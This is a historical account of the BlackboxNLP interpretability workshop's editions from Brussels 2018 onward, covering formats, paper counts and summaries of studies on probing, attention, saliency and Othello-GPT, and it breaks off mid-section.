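# The BlackboxNLP workshop from 2019 to 2025: venues, growth and format

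## How the workshop works, and its first two editions in Brussels and Florence

BlackboxNLP is a yearly one-day research workshop on how the neural networks that process human language work inside. NLP stands for natural language processing, and the "black box" is the network. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights, without anyone writing down the rules it ends up following. In the years before 2018, such networks became central to language and speech software. They were more accurate than earlier systems, but researchers understood them less. The workshop's founders wanted a meeting for people trying to find out what a network represents and computes, and they looked for ideas in psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as in machine learning.

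The workshop first met in Brussels in 2018 and then in Florence in 2019. It went online in 2020, and its eighth edition was in Suzhou, China, in 2025.

### A workshop inside a conference

Researchers in this field publish much of their work at conferences. A large conference sets aside a day or two for workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single subject with their own organisers, reviewers and proceedings. Two conferences have hosted BlackboxNLP: ACL (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) and EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing).

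Workshops have to compete for a place at a conference, and for 2019 these two conferences and NAACL, the association's North American meeting, ran a single competition. Under NAACL's *Joint Call for Workshop Proposals*, the judges weighed originality, impact and the quality of the organising team, and the conferences planned to ask past attendees which workshops they would go to. Plank and Riedel (2019), in *2019Q3 Reports*, counted 84 proposals, of which the chairs accepted 59. Almost three quarters of the proposals named ACL as their first choice, more than it could take.

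Researchers can submit archival papers or extended abstracts to BlackboxNLP. An archival paper reports finished, unpublished research in up to eight pages plus references. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Accepted papers appear in the proceedings as full publications. An extended abstract runs to two pages plus references and need not be anonymous. It can describe unfinished work or work already published outside NLP. On the 2019 website, the organisers promised to post the abstracts online but keep them out of the proceedings, so that authors could still submit the work elsewhere. Most accepted submissions of either kind become posters, and a few become twelve-minute talks with three more minutes for questions. Organisers changed some of these rules in later years.

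The proceedings go into the ACL Anthology, a free online archive of papers in computational linguistics.

### Brussels, 2018

The first edition took place on 1 November 2018 at EMNLP. Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University organised it with Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg University, and they received more submissions than they had expected. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019), their report on the workshop, lists 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups from EMNLP attendees. Their preface in *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018) lists 76 submissions. The programme had three invited talks, eight contributed talks and 47 posters.

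The report sorts most of the research into four themes:

- Changing a network's input and watching what happens to its performance. Søgaard and colleagues took the punctuation out of sentences and found that neural parsers suffered more than the older generation of parsers did.
- Testing whether a readable piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, can be recovered from a network's internal activations.
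- Building networks that are easier to interpret in the first place.
- Training networks on simplified or formal languages. Two groups used strings of matching brackets. Their networks coped with short strings and did badly on strings longer than those in training.

Alishahi and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no agreed way to tell a good analysis from a bad one. Some researchers asked people whether an explanation looked reasonable, but an explanation can look reasonable without being what caused the model's decision. The organisers also hoped for shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same problem and data, and the workshop's 2025 edition had one.

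### Probing, and the first best paper

The best-paper award in Brussels went to *Under the Hood*, by Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), a study built on the second of those themes. It used "diagnostic classifiers", a method now usually called probing. A researcher runs sentences through a trained network and records its activations, the values of its internal units at each word. The researcher then labels each record, for instance as "singular" or "plural", and trains a small second model to predict the label from the activations. If the second model beats chance on new sentences, the activations carry that information in some form.

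Giulianelli and colleagues studied how a language model keeps track of agreement between subject and verb. In "the dog near the cats sleeps", the verb has to agree with "dog" and not with the distracting noun "cats", which linguists call an attractor. Their model was a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained a separate classifier for each of five components in each layer, using 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb.

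A classifier identified the correct grammatical number from the second layer's memory cell 91% of the time in sentences where the LSTM went on to prefer the correct verb, and 65% of the time where it did not. The figures for the first layer were lower, at 76% and 58%.

They then trained one classifier per word position and tested each at all the other positions. Classifiers trained at the subject did poorly at later positions, while those trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked well at each other's positions. The LSTM seems to store number in one form when it reads the noun and in another until it reaches the verb. More surprisingly, in sentences the LSTM got wrong, the signal was already weaker at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. The attractor did damage too, and classifier accuracy in those sentences fell below chance after it.

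A known limitation of probing is that a network can contain information without using it. The classifier may even do the learning itself. Zhang and Bowman, also at the Brussels workshop, found that classifiers could recover parts of speech quite accurately from untrained networks with random weights.

Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the LSTM uses the information their classifier had found. They paused the LSTM just after the subject, changed its activations slightly to move the classifier towards the right answer, and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence. Accuracy on a standard agreement test rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, but the test has only 41 original sentences, so this was a rise from 32 correct to 35. The team also tested 369 nonsense versions of the same sentences, with other words of the same grammatical type swapped in. Accuracy on these rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a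 more reliable gain of 18 sentences. The results are decent evidence that the LSTM uses what the classifier found, though the method can't be used to improve a language model because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

### Florence, 2019

The second edition met on 1 August 2019 at ACL, in the Fortezza da Basso. The main conference had ended the day before, according to ACL's *2019Q3 Reports* (2019). Linzen and Chrupała stayed on as organisers, joined by Yonatan Belinkov of Harvard and MIT and by Dieuwke Hupkes of the University of Amsterdam, a co-author of *Under the Hood*. Sponsorship from Google, Facebook and Microsoft paid for student travel awards.

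The day ran from 9:00 to 17:40. It had two keynotes, two poster sessions, eight contributed talks in two blocks, and a panel discussion that replaced the third keynote of 2018. It closed with a best-paper award, though neither the website nor the proceedings lists the winner.

Arianna Bisazza of Leiden University gave the first keynote, on whether a model trained on several languages at once shares only word meanings between them or grammar too. The second speaker changed during the spring. ACL's *BlackboxNLP 2019* (2019), the call for papers, announced Ari Morcos of Facebook AI Research, and so did the copy, *BlackboxNLP*, that Hupkes (2019) sent to a linguistics mailing list in February. The final programme lists Michael F. Bonner of Johns Hopkins University instead, without explanation. Bonner spoke about how the visual cortex identifies where a person can walk in a scene. Although the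 topic was far from language, it suited the organisers' interests, since their report on Brussels had asked for more neuroscientists.

In the preface to *The BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, Linzen, Chrupała and colleagues (2019) report 29 archival papers and 16 extended abstracts. The total of 45 matches the programme, which consists of the eight talks and 37 posters. The table of contents, however, lists 28 papers. The missing one is probably a poster on word representations for Hungarian, which the programme includes among the archival papers but the table of contents omits.

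The Anthology lists 28 papers in *Proceedings of the 2019 ACL Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and colleagues, 2019). Its *BlackboxNLP* page shows 29 because the total also counts the front matter (the volume's title page, preface and programme), so the match with the preface's figure is a coincidence. Subtracting one from each year's Anthology total gives the number of papers to compare across years.

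The Brussels edition published 33 full papers and the Florence edition published 28. The Brussels volume looks twice as large as the Florence one because it also includes 23 extended abstracts.

It is unclear whether interest in the workshop rose or fell between 2018 and 2019. The organisers published no submission total for 2019, so there is no acceptance rate, and no one published a head count. Two weeks before the event, when ACL had 3,024 registrations, Lenci, Magnini and Montemagni (2019), in *2019Q3 Reports*, named BlackboxNLP as one of the four most popular workshops, each with more than 400 expected participants. This does not establish a decline from the 600 sign-ups of 2018, because "more than 400" is only a lower bound and both figures count people who planned to attend rather than those who did.

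The research was as varied as in the first year. A large share of the papers still studied recurrent networks. Arras and colleagues compared methods of explaining these networks' decisions, and Chowdhury and Zamparelli studied how an LSTM adapts to ungrammatical sentences. Several papers dealt with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a network, including one on how embeddings reflect relations between words built from the same root. Yu, Vu and Kuhn returned to matching brackets. Other papers covered political bias in news headlines, similarities between language models and brain activity, and questions about pictures.

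No title in the 2018 Brussels programme mentions BERT, a language model that Google had released only weeks before the workshop. Five of the 45 titles in Florence do, including that of the last talk of the day.

### *What Does BERT Look At?*

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied BERT's attention, the mechanism by which the model combines information from different words. BERT reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each. An attention head computes three further vectors from each token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then produces an output *o* for token *i* by mixing the values of all the tokens:

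$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^\top k_l)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weight αᵢⱼ is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, and the weights for each token add up to 1. The version of BERT in the study has twelve layers with twelve heads each, or 144 heads in all.

Clark and colleagues first measured where BERT's attention heads attend over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. More surprisingly, over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places at the end of each text. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that are not nouns it attends mostly to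 the separator. They tested the idea by measuring how much BERT's output would change if the attention to the separator changed, and found that from layer 5 upwards it would hardly change at all.

Next they tested the heads on grammar, with no extra training. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of the grammatical partner, and scored these predictions against hand-annotated newspaper text. For each grammatical relation, the baseline always picked the word at the fixed distance that worked best.

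| Relation | Best single head | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner of a noun ("the" in "the cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object of a verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject of a verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The paper became known for the results in the top rows, which are striking because nobody had taught BERT any grammar. Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation will inflate the scores a little, though not by forty points. No single head handles syntax in general, and for some relations in the bottom rows the best head barely does better than counting words. One head also did fairly well at coreference, the task of finding which earlier phrase a word such as "she" refers to. It was right 65% of the time, against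 69% for a simple rule-based system.

Since the knowledge was spread over many heads, Clark and colleagues also trained a probe on all of them together. It estimates the probability that word *i* is the grammatical head of word *j*, the word that *j* depends on, from a weighted sum of the attention between the two in both directions:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k} w_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

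Here *k* runs over the attention heads, and training sets only the weights *w* and *u*. This probe found the right word 61% of the time. A second version, whose weights also depend on the two words involved, reached 77%. A model that used the same word information and the distance between the words, but not attention, reached 58%. The most useful comparison was with a BERT whose weights were random except for its embeddings, on which the probe scored 30%. This low score partly answers the concern raised in Brussels that the probe itself does the learning.

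### Attention as explanation

By the time of the Florence workshop, researchers were already disputing whether attention weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had found that the weights often fail to correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights can lead to the same prediction. Clark and colleagues replied that they were asking what BERT had learned, and that a head that finds direct objects is evidence of this even if the model does not always rely on it. That seems fair, but their results, like those of ordinary probing, do not show whether the network uses the information it contains.

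The dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions remains unresolved. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weight to zero and found that the prediction often stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

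Researchers still use attention weights, but with more checking than before. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats them as a partial explanation of which laws a model applies to a court case, and tests this by deleting the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) shifts 16 to 24% of the attention in text-generating models, then checks whether their behaviour changes in the predicted direction. According to the same paper, the use of attention weights as evidence about a model's behaviour is still contested.

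## The online edition of 2020 and the two-part programme of 2021

The COVID-19 pandemic pushed the field's conferences online in 2020. ACL (2020) described its meeting that year as the first virtual conference in the community's history. ACL received a record 3,429 submissions, more than twice as many as two years earlier. It also added a track on interpreting and analysing models, which gave the workshop's subject a place in the main programme of a large conference.

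### Three blocks in 2020

BlackboxNLP met online at EMNLP on 20 November 2020. To suit participants from California to China, the organisers split the programme into three blocks and scheduled every talk and poster twice. The timetable ran from 8:00 to 3:45 the next morning, London time (BlackboxNLP, 2020). Speakers streamed their talks over Zoom, and listeners typed questions in a separate chat program. The posters were in Gather.town, a virtual venue.

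The repeats did not help everyone equally. The six contributed talks and two of the three keynotes each ran in two different blocks, but Anna Rogers gave her keynote twice in the first block. Her sessions fell in the late afternoon and evening in China, and at 12:15 and 4:15 a.m. on the American West Coast.

Rogers, of the University of Copenhagen, spoke about the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could do the same job on its own. Rogers asked whether this holds for BERT and whether such subnetworks can explain its performance. Roger Levy of MIT compared language models with people, using methods from psycholinguistics. Models trained on a lot of text did impressively well, but when training data was scarce, models with a symbolic component had a clear advantage. Idan Blank of UCLA proposed using the brain and language models to study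 each other. In people, language is partly separate from the rest of high-level thought, and Blank argued that this should narrow expectations of language models.

### Two programmes in 2021

A year later, EMNLP (2021) planned a hybrid conference in Punta Cana, Dominican Republic, with online and on-site speakers in the same sessions. BlackboxNLP instead ran two programmes back to back on 11 November. The timetable in ACL's *Proceedings of the Fourth BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2021) lists a virtual programme from 2:00 to 8:45 and a hybrid one from 9:00 to 18:15. It gives no time zone, but the times are presumably Punta Cana's, in which case the virtual programme would have started at 14:00 in China and 7:00 in Amsterdam.

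All three keynote speakers appeared in both halves. Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam led a group that had worked on probing since 2016, according to the 2021 workshop website. Ana Marasović of the Allen Institute for AI built models that gave readable explanations of their decisions, and Sara Hooker of Google Brain worked on interpretability, fairness and making models smaller. The organisers presented a best-paper award at the start of the hybrid half, but the proceedings do not name the winner.

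None of the three founders was still an organiser in 2021. Linzen had left after the Florence workshop, and Alishahi and Chrupała had left after the 2020 edition. The new organisers included Mario Giulianelli, who had won the best-paper award at the Brussels workshop.

### How many papers

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Archival papers through the workshop's own review | 31 | 41 |
| Archival papers through ACL Rolling Review | – | 2 |
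| Shared-mission paper | 1 | – |
| **Papers in the proceedings** | **32** | **43** |
| Extended abstracts | 9 | 8 |
| Findings posters | 24 | 11 |

Most of these figures come from the prefaces to the 2021 volume and to ACL's *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2020). The 2020 preface gives no number for the Findings posters, but BlackboxNLP's detailed programme lists 24 different titles.

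The proceedings grew by a third, but the total number of pieces of work in the table fell from 65 in 2020 to 62 in 2021.

Neither preface gives a submission total, so it is unclear whether more people submitted in 2021 or the organisers accepted a larger share. The 2020 preface mentions a "submission number 70", but this only identifies one paper in the submission system. The numbering also includes papers that are later withdrawn, and BlackboxNLP had withdrawals because authors could send the same paper to EMNLP but had to retract it from the workshop if EMNLP accepted it. The list of reviewers grew from 46 names to about 100, which may point to more submissions or just to a lighter load for each reviewer.

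### New ways into the programme

Findings is a companion volume for papers that a conference considers sound but has no room for in its main programme. BlackboxNLP began accepting related Findings papers for poster presentation in 2020. These papers made up more than a third of the work at that year's edition but did not appear in its proceedings. The 2021 edition included four papers from ACL's Findings volume and seven from EMNLP's.

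ACL Rolling Review, which began to supply papers in 2021, separates reviewing from acceptance. Authors submit a paper to a reviewing system that several conferences share. They can then send the paper and its reviews to a conference or workshop, which decides whether to accept it. The final call for papers, in *BlackboxNLP 2021 (at EMNLP)* (Pinter, 2021), gave authors with finished reviews until 27 August, three weeks after the ordinary deadline, if they had entered the system before 15 July.

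The founders had hoped for shared tasks since Brussels, and in 2020 the organisers tried something similar under the name "shared interpretation mission". It contributed one paper to the proceedings, about a piece of software. Jumelet (2020), in *diagNNose*, presented an open-source library that collects several analysis methods in one place. It works on LSTMs and on transformers, the family of attention-based networks to which BERT belongs. A researcher records a model's activations once and can then run different analyses:

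- Grammar tests check whether the model gives the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the incorrect one.
- Diagnostic classifiers come with "control tasks", in which the same classifier trains on random labels. If it does well on those too, its success on the real labels says little about the model.
- Feature attributions split the model's score for a word into contributions from each input word, which add up to the score. The method approximates the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a result.

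Jumelet tried the library on subject-verb agreement, the problem that Giulianelli and colleagues had studied in Brussels. All four models in the case study were almost perfect on simple sentences but had trouble with sentences such as "The women near John remember", where a singular name follows a plural subject. BERT got 88.4% of these right, the LSTM 68.9% and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, 65.9%. DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa, got only 32.4%. In a sentence about "the athletes above Barbara", the attributions showed that "athletes" contributed too little to DistilRoBERTa's choice of verb to outweigh the other words. This is only one example, so it shows how the library can be used more than it explains DistilRoBERTa's errors.

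### Eight BERT titles a year

Eight of the 32 printed papers in 2020 (25%) and eight of the 43 in 2021 (19%) have BERT or a variant of it in the title, counting coinages such as "BERTnesia" and "BERToids". With extended abstracts included, the number rose from five of 45 titles at Florence in 2019 to ten of 41 in 2020. LSTMs, the subject of many early papers, appear in one title in 2020 and none in 2021.

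More papers used BERT than their titles suggest. Jumelet's case study and several of the studies of "transformers" or "language models" used it without naming it there.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Much of this research examined a single copy of a model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) asked in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* whether another training run would have given the same result. They posted the paper online a year before presenting it at the 2020 workshop.

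McCoy and colleagues studied natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned BERT (trained it further for this task) 100 times on the same dataset, MNLI, starting each time from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

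The 100 models performed almost identically on new MNLI examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of answers on average. Of the 9,815 examples, 6,526 were answered correctly by every model and 526 by none.

McCoy and colleagues then ran the models on HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The results below are for sentence pairs on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%, and a model that always followed the shortcut would score 0%.

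| Type of sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| With a prepositional phrase ("the tourist by the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| With a relative clause ("the author who the judge advised") | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| With a conjunction ("the athlete and the judge") | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five types together | 5% | 55% | 28% |

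The spread is remarkable for models that look identical on the standard test. But the best of the 100 scored only 55% overall, so even the lucky runs hadn't mastered syntax and were only relying less on the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end in many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that small accidents decide which one a model reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the better and worse models on this part of HANS in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning two groups of solutions with a barrier of worse ones between them.

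Some of the difference between training runs can also come from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on a different task. For the smaller size, which McCoy and colleagues had used, the error rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. Most of that variation came from which examples happened to be in the test set, and the estimated standard deviation for an unlimited test set was 0.21 points. For the larger size the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs. The choice of test examples does not explain a range from 0% to 66%.

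A finding about one fine-tuned model may therefore not hold for another. This is less of a problem for the attention results that Clark and colleagues presented in Florence, because they studied BERT before any fine-tuning. But McCoy and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining, and they suspected that doing so would make the models vary even more.

### The case for saliency methods

The argument over attention as explanation continued in 2020. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions when methods designed for that already existed. They observed that most papers in the debate shared the often unstated goal of finding the input words that mattered most to a prediction. The intended user was usually a developer, who needs an explanation to be faithful to the model more than to sound plausible.

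Bastings and Filippova saw no good case for using attention for that goal and that user. An attention weight describes one intermediate step of the computation, when the vector for each word may already contain information from other words. Saliency methods usually follow the whole path from the input to the prediction. Researchers even tested attention by comparing it with saliency scores, which they could have used directly. Convenience is also a weak reason to choose attention, since a basic saliency score takes one line of code.

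The simplest of these methods, occlusion, blanks out a word and measures how much the prediction changes. Others use the gradient, which gives the effect on the output of a tiny change in the input. The gradient can be close to zero even for an important word if the model is already confident. Integrated gradients, a popular method, avoids this by averaging the gradient over *m* steps between a neutral input *b*, such as all zeros, and the real input *x*:

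$$\text{saliency}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\Big(b + \frac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)\cdot(x_i - b_i)$$

Here *f* with subscript *c* is the model's score for class *c*, and *x* with subscript *i* is the vector for word *i*.

One of several existing objections came from Vashishth and colleagues, who had argued that the debate focused on the wrong tasks. Most of the evidence against attention came from text classifiers, which perform almost as well with random attention weights, whereas translation systems get much worse without proper attention. Bastings and Filippova accepted that the findings might not carry over to other tasks, but pointed out that Ding and colleagues had compared attention with saliency methods on translation and found saliency better at matching words with their translations.

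Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention can be one explanation among several still holds if the goal is different. Bastings and Filippova cited a study in which attention trained with human guidance helped people finish a task faster. They also considered it perfectly reasonable to study what attention does inside a model, as Clark and colleagues had done. The disagreement was evidently friendly, since Pinter and Bastings organised the 2021 workshop together.

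It is harder to decide which saliency method to trust. Bastings and Filippova endorsed none and acknowledged that some are unreliable. Occlusion, for instance, may change a prediction only because a sentence with part of it removed looks unlike anything in the training data. Their argument against attention is convincing for the goal they set, but it does not establish that the alternatives are accurate.

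### Human explanations

Integrated gradients were central to one of the six talks of 2021. In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) compared the words that influence a model with the words that people expect to influence it. They used ANLI, a collection of inference examples whose annotators had written sentences to fool a model. Whenever annotators succeeded, they explained what the right answer was and why they thought the model had missed it.

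Prasad and colleagues turned these explanations into importance scores for individual words in three ways. The simplest was to mark every word of the example that also appeared in the explanation, except very common words. They also trained a model on the explanations and took its integrated gradients. Finally, three of the researchers read 60 examples and marked the words they believed the annotator had in mind.

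They then measured alignment, the correlation *r* between these scores and the model's own integrated gradients. To remove accidental patterns, they subtracted the correlation obtained with an explanation of some other, randomly chosen example:

$$\Delta A = \tanh\Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[\operatorname{arctanh} r(x) - \operatorname{arctanh} r_{\text{random}}(x)\big]\Big)$$

*D* is the set of examples. The arctanh puts correlations on a scale suitable for averaging, and the tanh converts the average back. The alignment scores below are for the 60 examples, all of which every model got wrong.

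| Model | Accuracy on ANLI | Alignment, shared words | Alignment, researchers' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.0% | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| ELECTRA-base | 52.3% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.5% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| LSTM-based model | 40.0% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 49.2% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.4% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-large | 58.1% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Model that ignores word order | 35.8% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

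BERT-base came first on all three measures, and all three transformers were better aligned in their small versions than in their large ones. However, the last row shows that smaller models are not always better.

Accuracy did not predict alignment. Without the model that ignores word order, the correlation between them was −0.04 on the researchers' marks. In one check on a larger set of examples, the correlation was 0.39 for the shared-words measure, so accuracy and alignment may not be entirely independent. Prasad and colleagues also expected well-aligned models to avoid the shortcuts in HANS, since people don't expect a model to use them, but found no significant link.

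The measurements are rough. The shared-words scores correlated only weakly with the researchers' marks (0.24), and the trained model's scores correlated even less (0.14). The models got every example wrong, so the results may not apply to correct answers. The annotators were also explaining the mistakes of whichever model they had just fooled, not those of the eight models in the table.

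## Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Miami, 2022 to 2024

BlackboxNLP met at EMNLP in each of the next three years, with both in-person and online attendance. During this time mechanistic interpretability became a regular part of the programme. The term usually means research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, but two former organisers questioned its meaning at the 2024 workshop.

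### Three more editions

The fifth edition took place in Abu Dhabi on 8 December 2022. Jasmijn Bastings, Yonatan Belinkov and Dieuwke Hupkes organised it with Yanai Elazar, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe. BlackboxNLP (2022) scheduled one poster session in the conference hall and two online. The programme lists all 78 works for both online sessions but only 39 for the hall.

The sixth edition was in Singapore on 7 December 2023. Belinkov, an organiser since Florence, was the only organiser to stay on. The new organisers were Sophie Hao, Najoung Kim, Arya McCarthy, Hosein Mohebbi and Jaap Jumelet, who had written the diagNNose library. The virtual posters were in Gather.town, as in 2020, and ran at the same time as the physical ones (BlackboxNLP, 2023). The session began at 11:00 in Singapore, which was 4:00 in Amsterdam and 22:00 the previous evening in New York. Abu Dhabi had given distant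 participants more choice, with online sessions at 8:00 and 16:00.

Belinkov, Jumelet, Kim and Mohebbi stayed on as organizers for the seventh edition, held in Miami on 15 November 2024. Hanjie Chen of Rice University and Aaron Mueller of Northeastern University and the Technion joined them. The host conference was again hybrid, according to *EMNLP 2024* (2024) from Underline, the conference's online platform.

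### Submissions and papers

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions of both kinds | 76 | 66 |
| Archival papers | 37 | 29 |
| Extended abstracts | 13 | 17 |
| Share of submissions accepted | 66% | 70% |
| Findings posters | 28 | 19 |

The 2022 workshop received 76 submissions, as many as the 2018 workshop in Brussels. The 2022 preface called this "an impressive number". The 37 archival papers were presented as four talks and 33 posters. In 2023 the number of talks doubled to eight, while the number of papers fell. The acceptance rates cover archival papers and extended abstracts together, so the rate for archival papers alone may have been quite different.

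The 2023 figures come from the preface, but the programme in the same volume differs slightly, listing 24 Findings posters and 18 extended abstracts. Presumably the organisers added some work after writing the preface. By the programme's count, the Singapore edition had 71 pieces of work, compared with 78 in Abu Dhabi.

The Anthology's *BlackboxNLP* page lists 36 items for 2024, which are the front matter and 35 papers. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 volumes contain 37, 29 and 35 papers respectively, all fewer than the 43 in 2021.

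### Changing rules for authors

In 2020, authors could submit the same paper to EMNLP and to the workshop. BlackboxNLP (2022) barred this for archival papers. According to its 2023 website, the workshop allowed it again if the other venue did too. Submissions fell by ten that year despite the looser rule. Authors could post preprints under either rule.

The submission system changed back and forth as well. Authors used OpenReview in 2022, Softconf in 2023 and OpenReview again in 2024.

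The rule for extended abstracts changed between the first and last calls for papers in 2024. The 2023 call (BlackboxNLP, 2023) allowed work that had already appeared only if the venue was outside NLP, and the first 2024 call (BlackboxNLP, 2024) kept this rule. BlackboxNLP's *Last Call for Papers* (2024) allowed work that had appeared, or was due to appear, in any other venue in 2024 or 2025. Researchers with a paper at a large NLP conference could now present it at the workshop without going through the Findings route. The last call also allowed papers with reviews from ACL Rolling Review, as the workshop had in 2021.

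### Mechanistic interpretability enters the programme

Two of the three keynotes in Abu Dhabi were about mechanisms inside language models. Catherine Olsson of the AI company Anthropic spoke about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Anna Kowalska" and later "Anna", an induction head raises the probability of "Kowalska". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information to each token about the token before it. The later one, the induction head, finds a token whose predecessor matches the current token and copies it.

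Olsson hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict later words in a text better than earlier ones because it has more context. The heads appeared at the same point in training as this ability suddenly improved. Olsson called the evidence preliminary and indirect. It was strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but correlational for larger models of the usual design.

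David Bau of Northeastern University spoke about editing a model's weights directly. Bau used causal mediation analysis, which changes an internal component and measures the effect on the output, to find where a model stores a fact. A method called ROME then rewrites the weights there. The difficulty is making the new fact hold across rewordings of the question without disturbing unrelated facts. Lena Voita of Facebook AI Research gave the remaining keynote, on how translation systems learn. At different stages of training, these systems mainly learn to produce text in the target language, to translate words, and to handle word order.

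Mechanistic interpretability appears in the 2023 call and preface, but not in the topic list of the 2022 preface. The 2023 workshop in Singapore ended with an hour-long panel on it. In his keynote, "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning", Antoine Bosselut of EPFL described small subnetworks that a model needs to express particular pieces of knowledge. Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ETH Zurich gave the other keynote, on causal methods for studying a model's behaviour and internals.

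The printed papers changed more slowly. None of the 29 titles in the 2023 volume contains "mechanistic" or "circuit", though the title of one extended abstract contains "Mechanistically" and another contains "Circuits". Titles understate the shift. For example, Chintam and colleagues gave a talk on finding and adapting the components responsible for gender bias in a language model. Probing was still common, appearing in eight of 37 titles in 2022 and four of 29 in 2023. BERT and its variants had fallen to two titles in 2022 and three in 2023.

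### The board inside Othello-GPT

One of the eight talks in Singapore showed how close the new research could be to the old. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues had trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves with a legal one. Its input contained only the names of squares, such as "A4", with no rules or description of the board. Its moves were still legal more than 99% of the time, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

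Li and colleagues probed the network's activations to see whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, did badly, but a probe with an extra, non-linear layer did well, so they concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but changed the labels to whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. If the network stores ownership, a linear probe for colour needs a direction that reverses its meaning every turn, which a fixed weighted sum can't provide.

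| Method | Best accuracy per square |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on a network with random weights | 37.0% |
| Always guessing the likeliest state at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The probe scored poorly on the random network, so it is unlikely that the probe was computing the board state itself, which is a long-standing concern about probing.

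Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information, much as Giulianelli and colleagues had done with verbs in 2018. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}}$$

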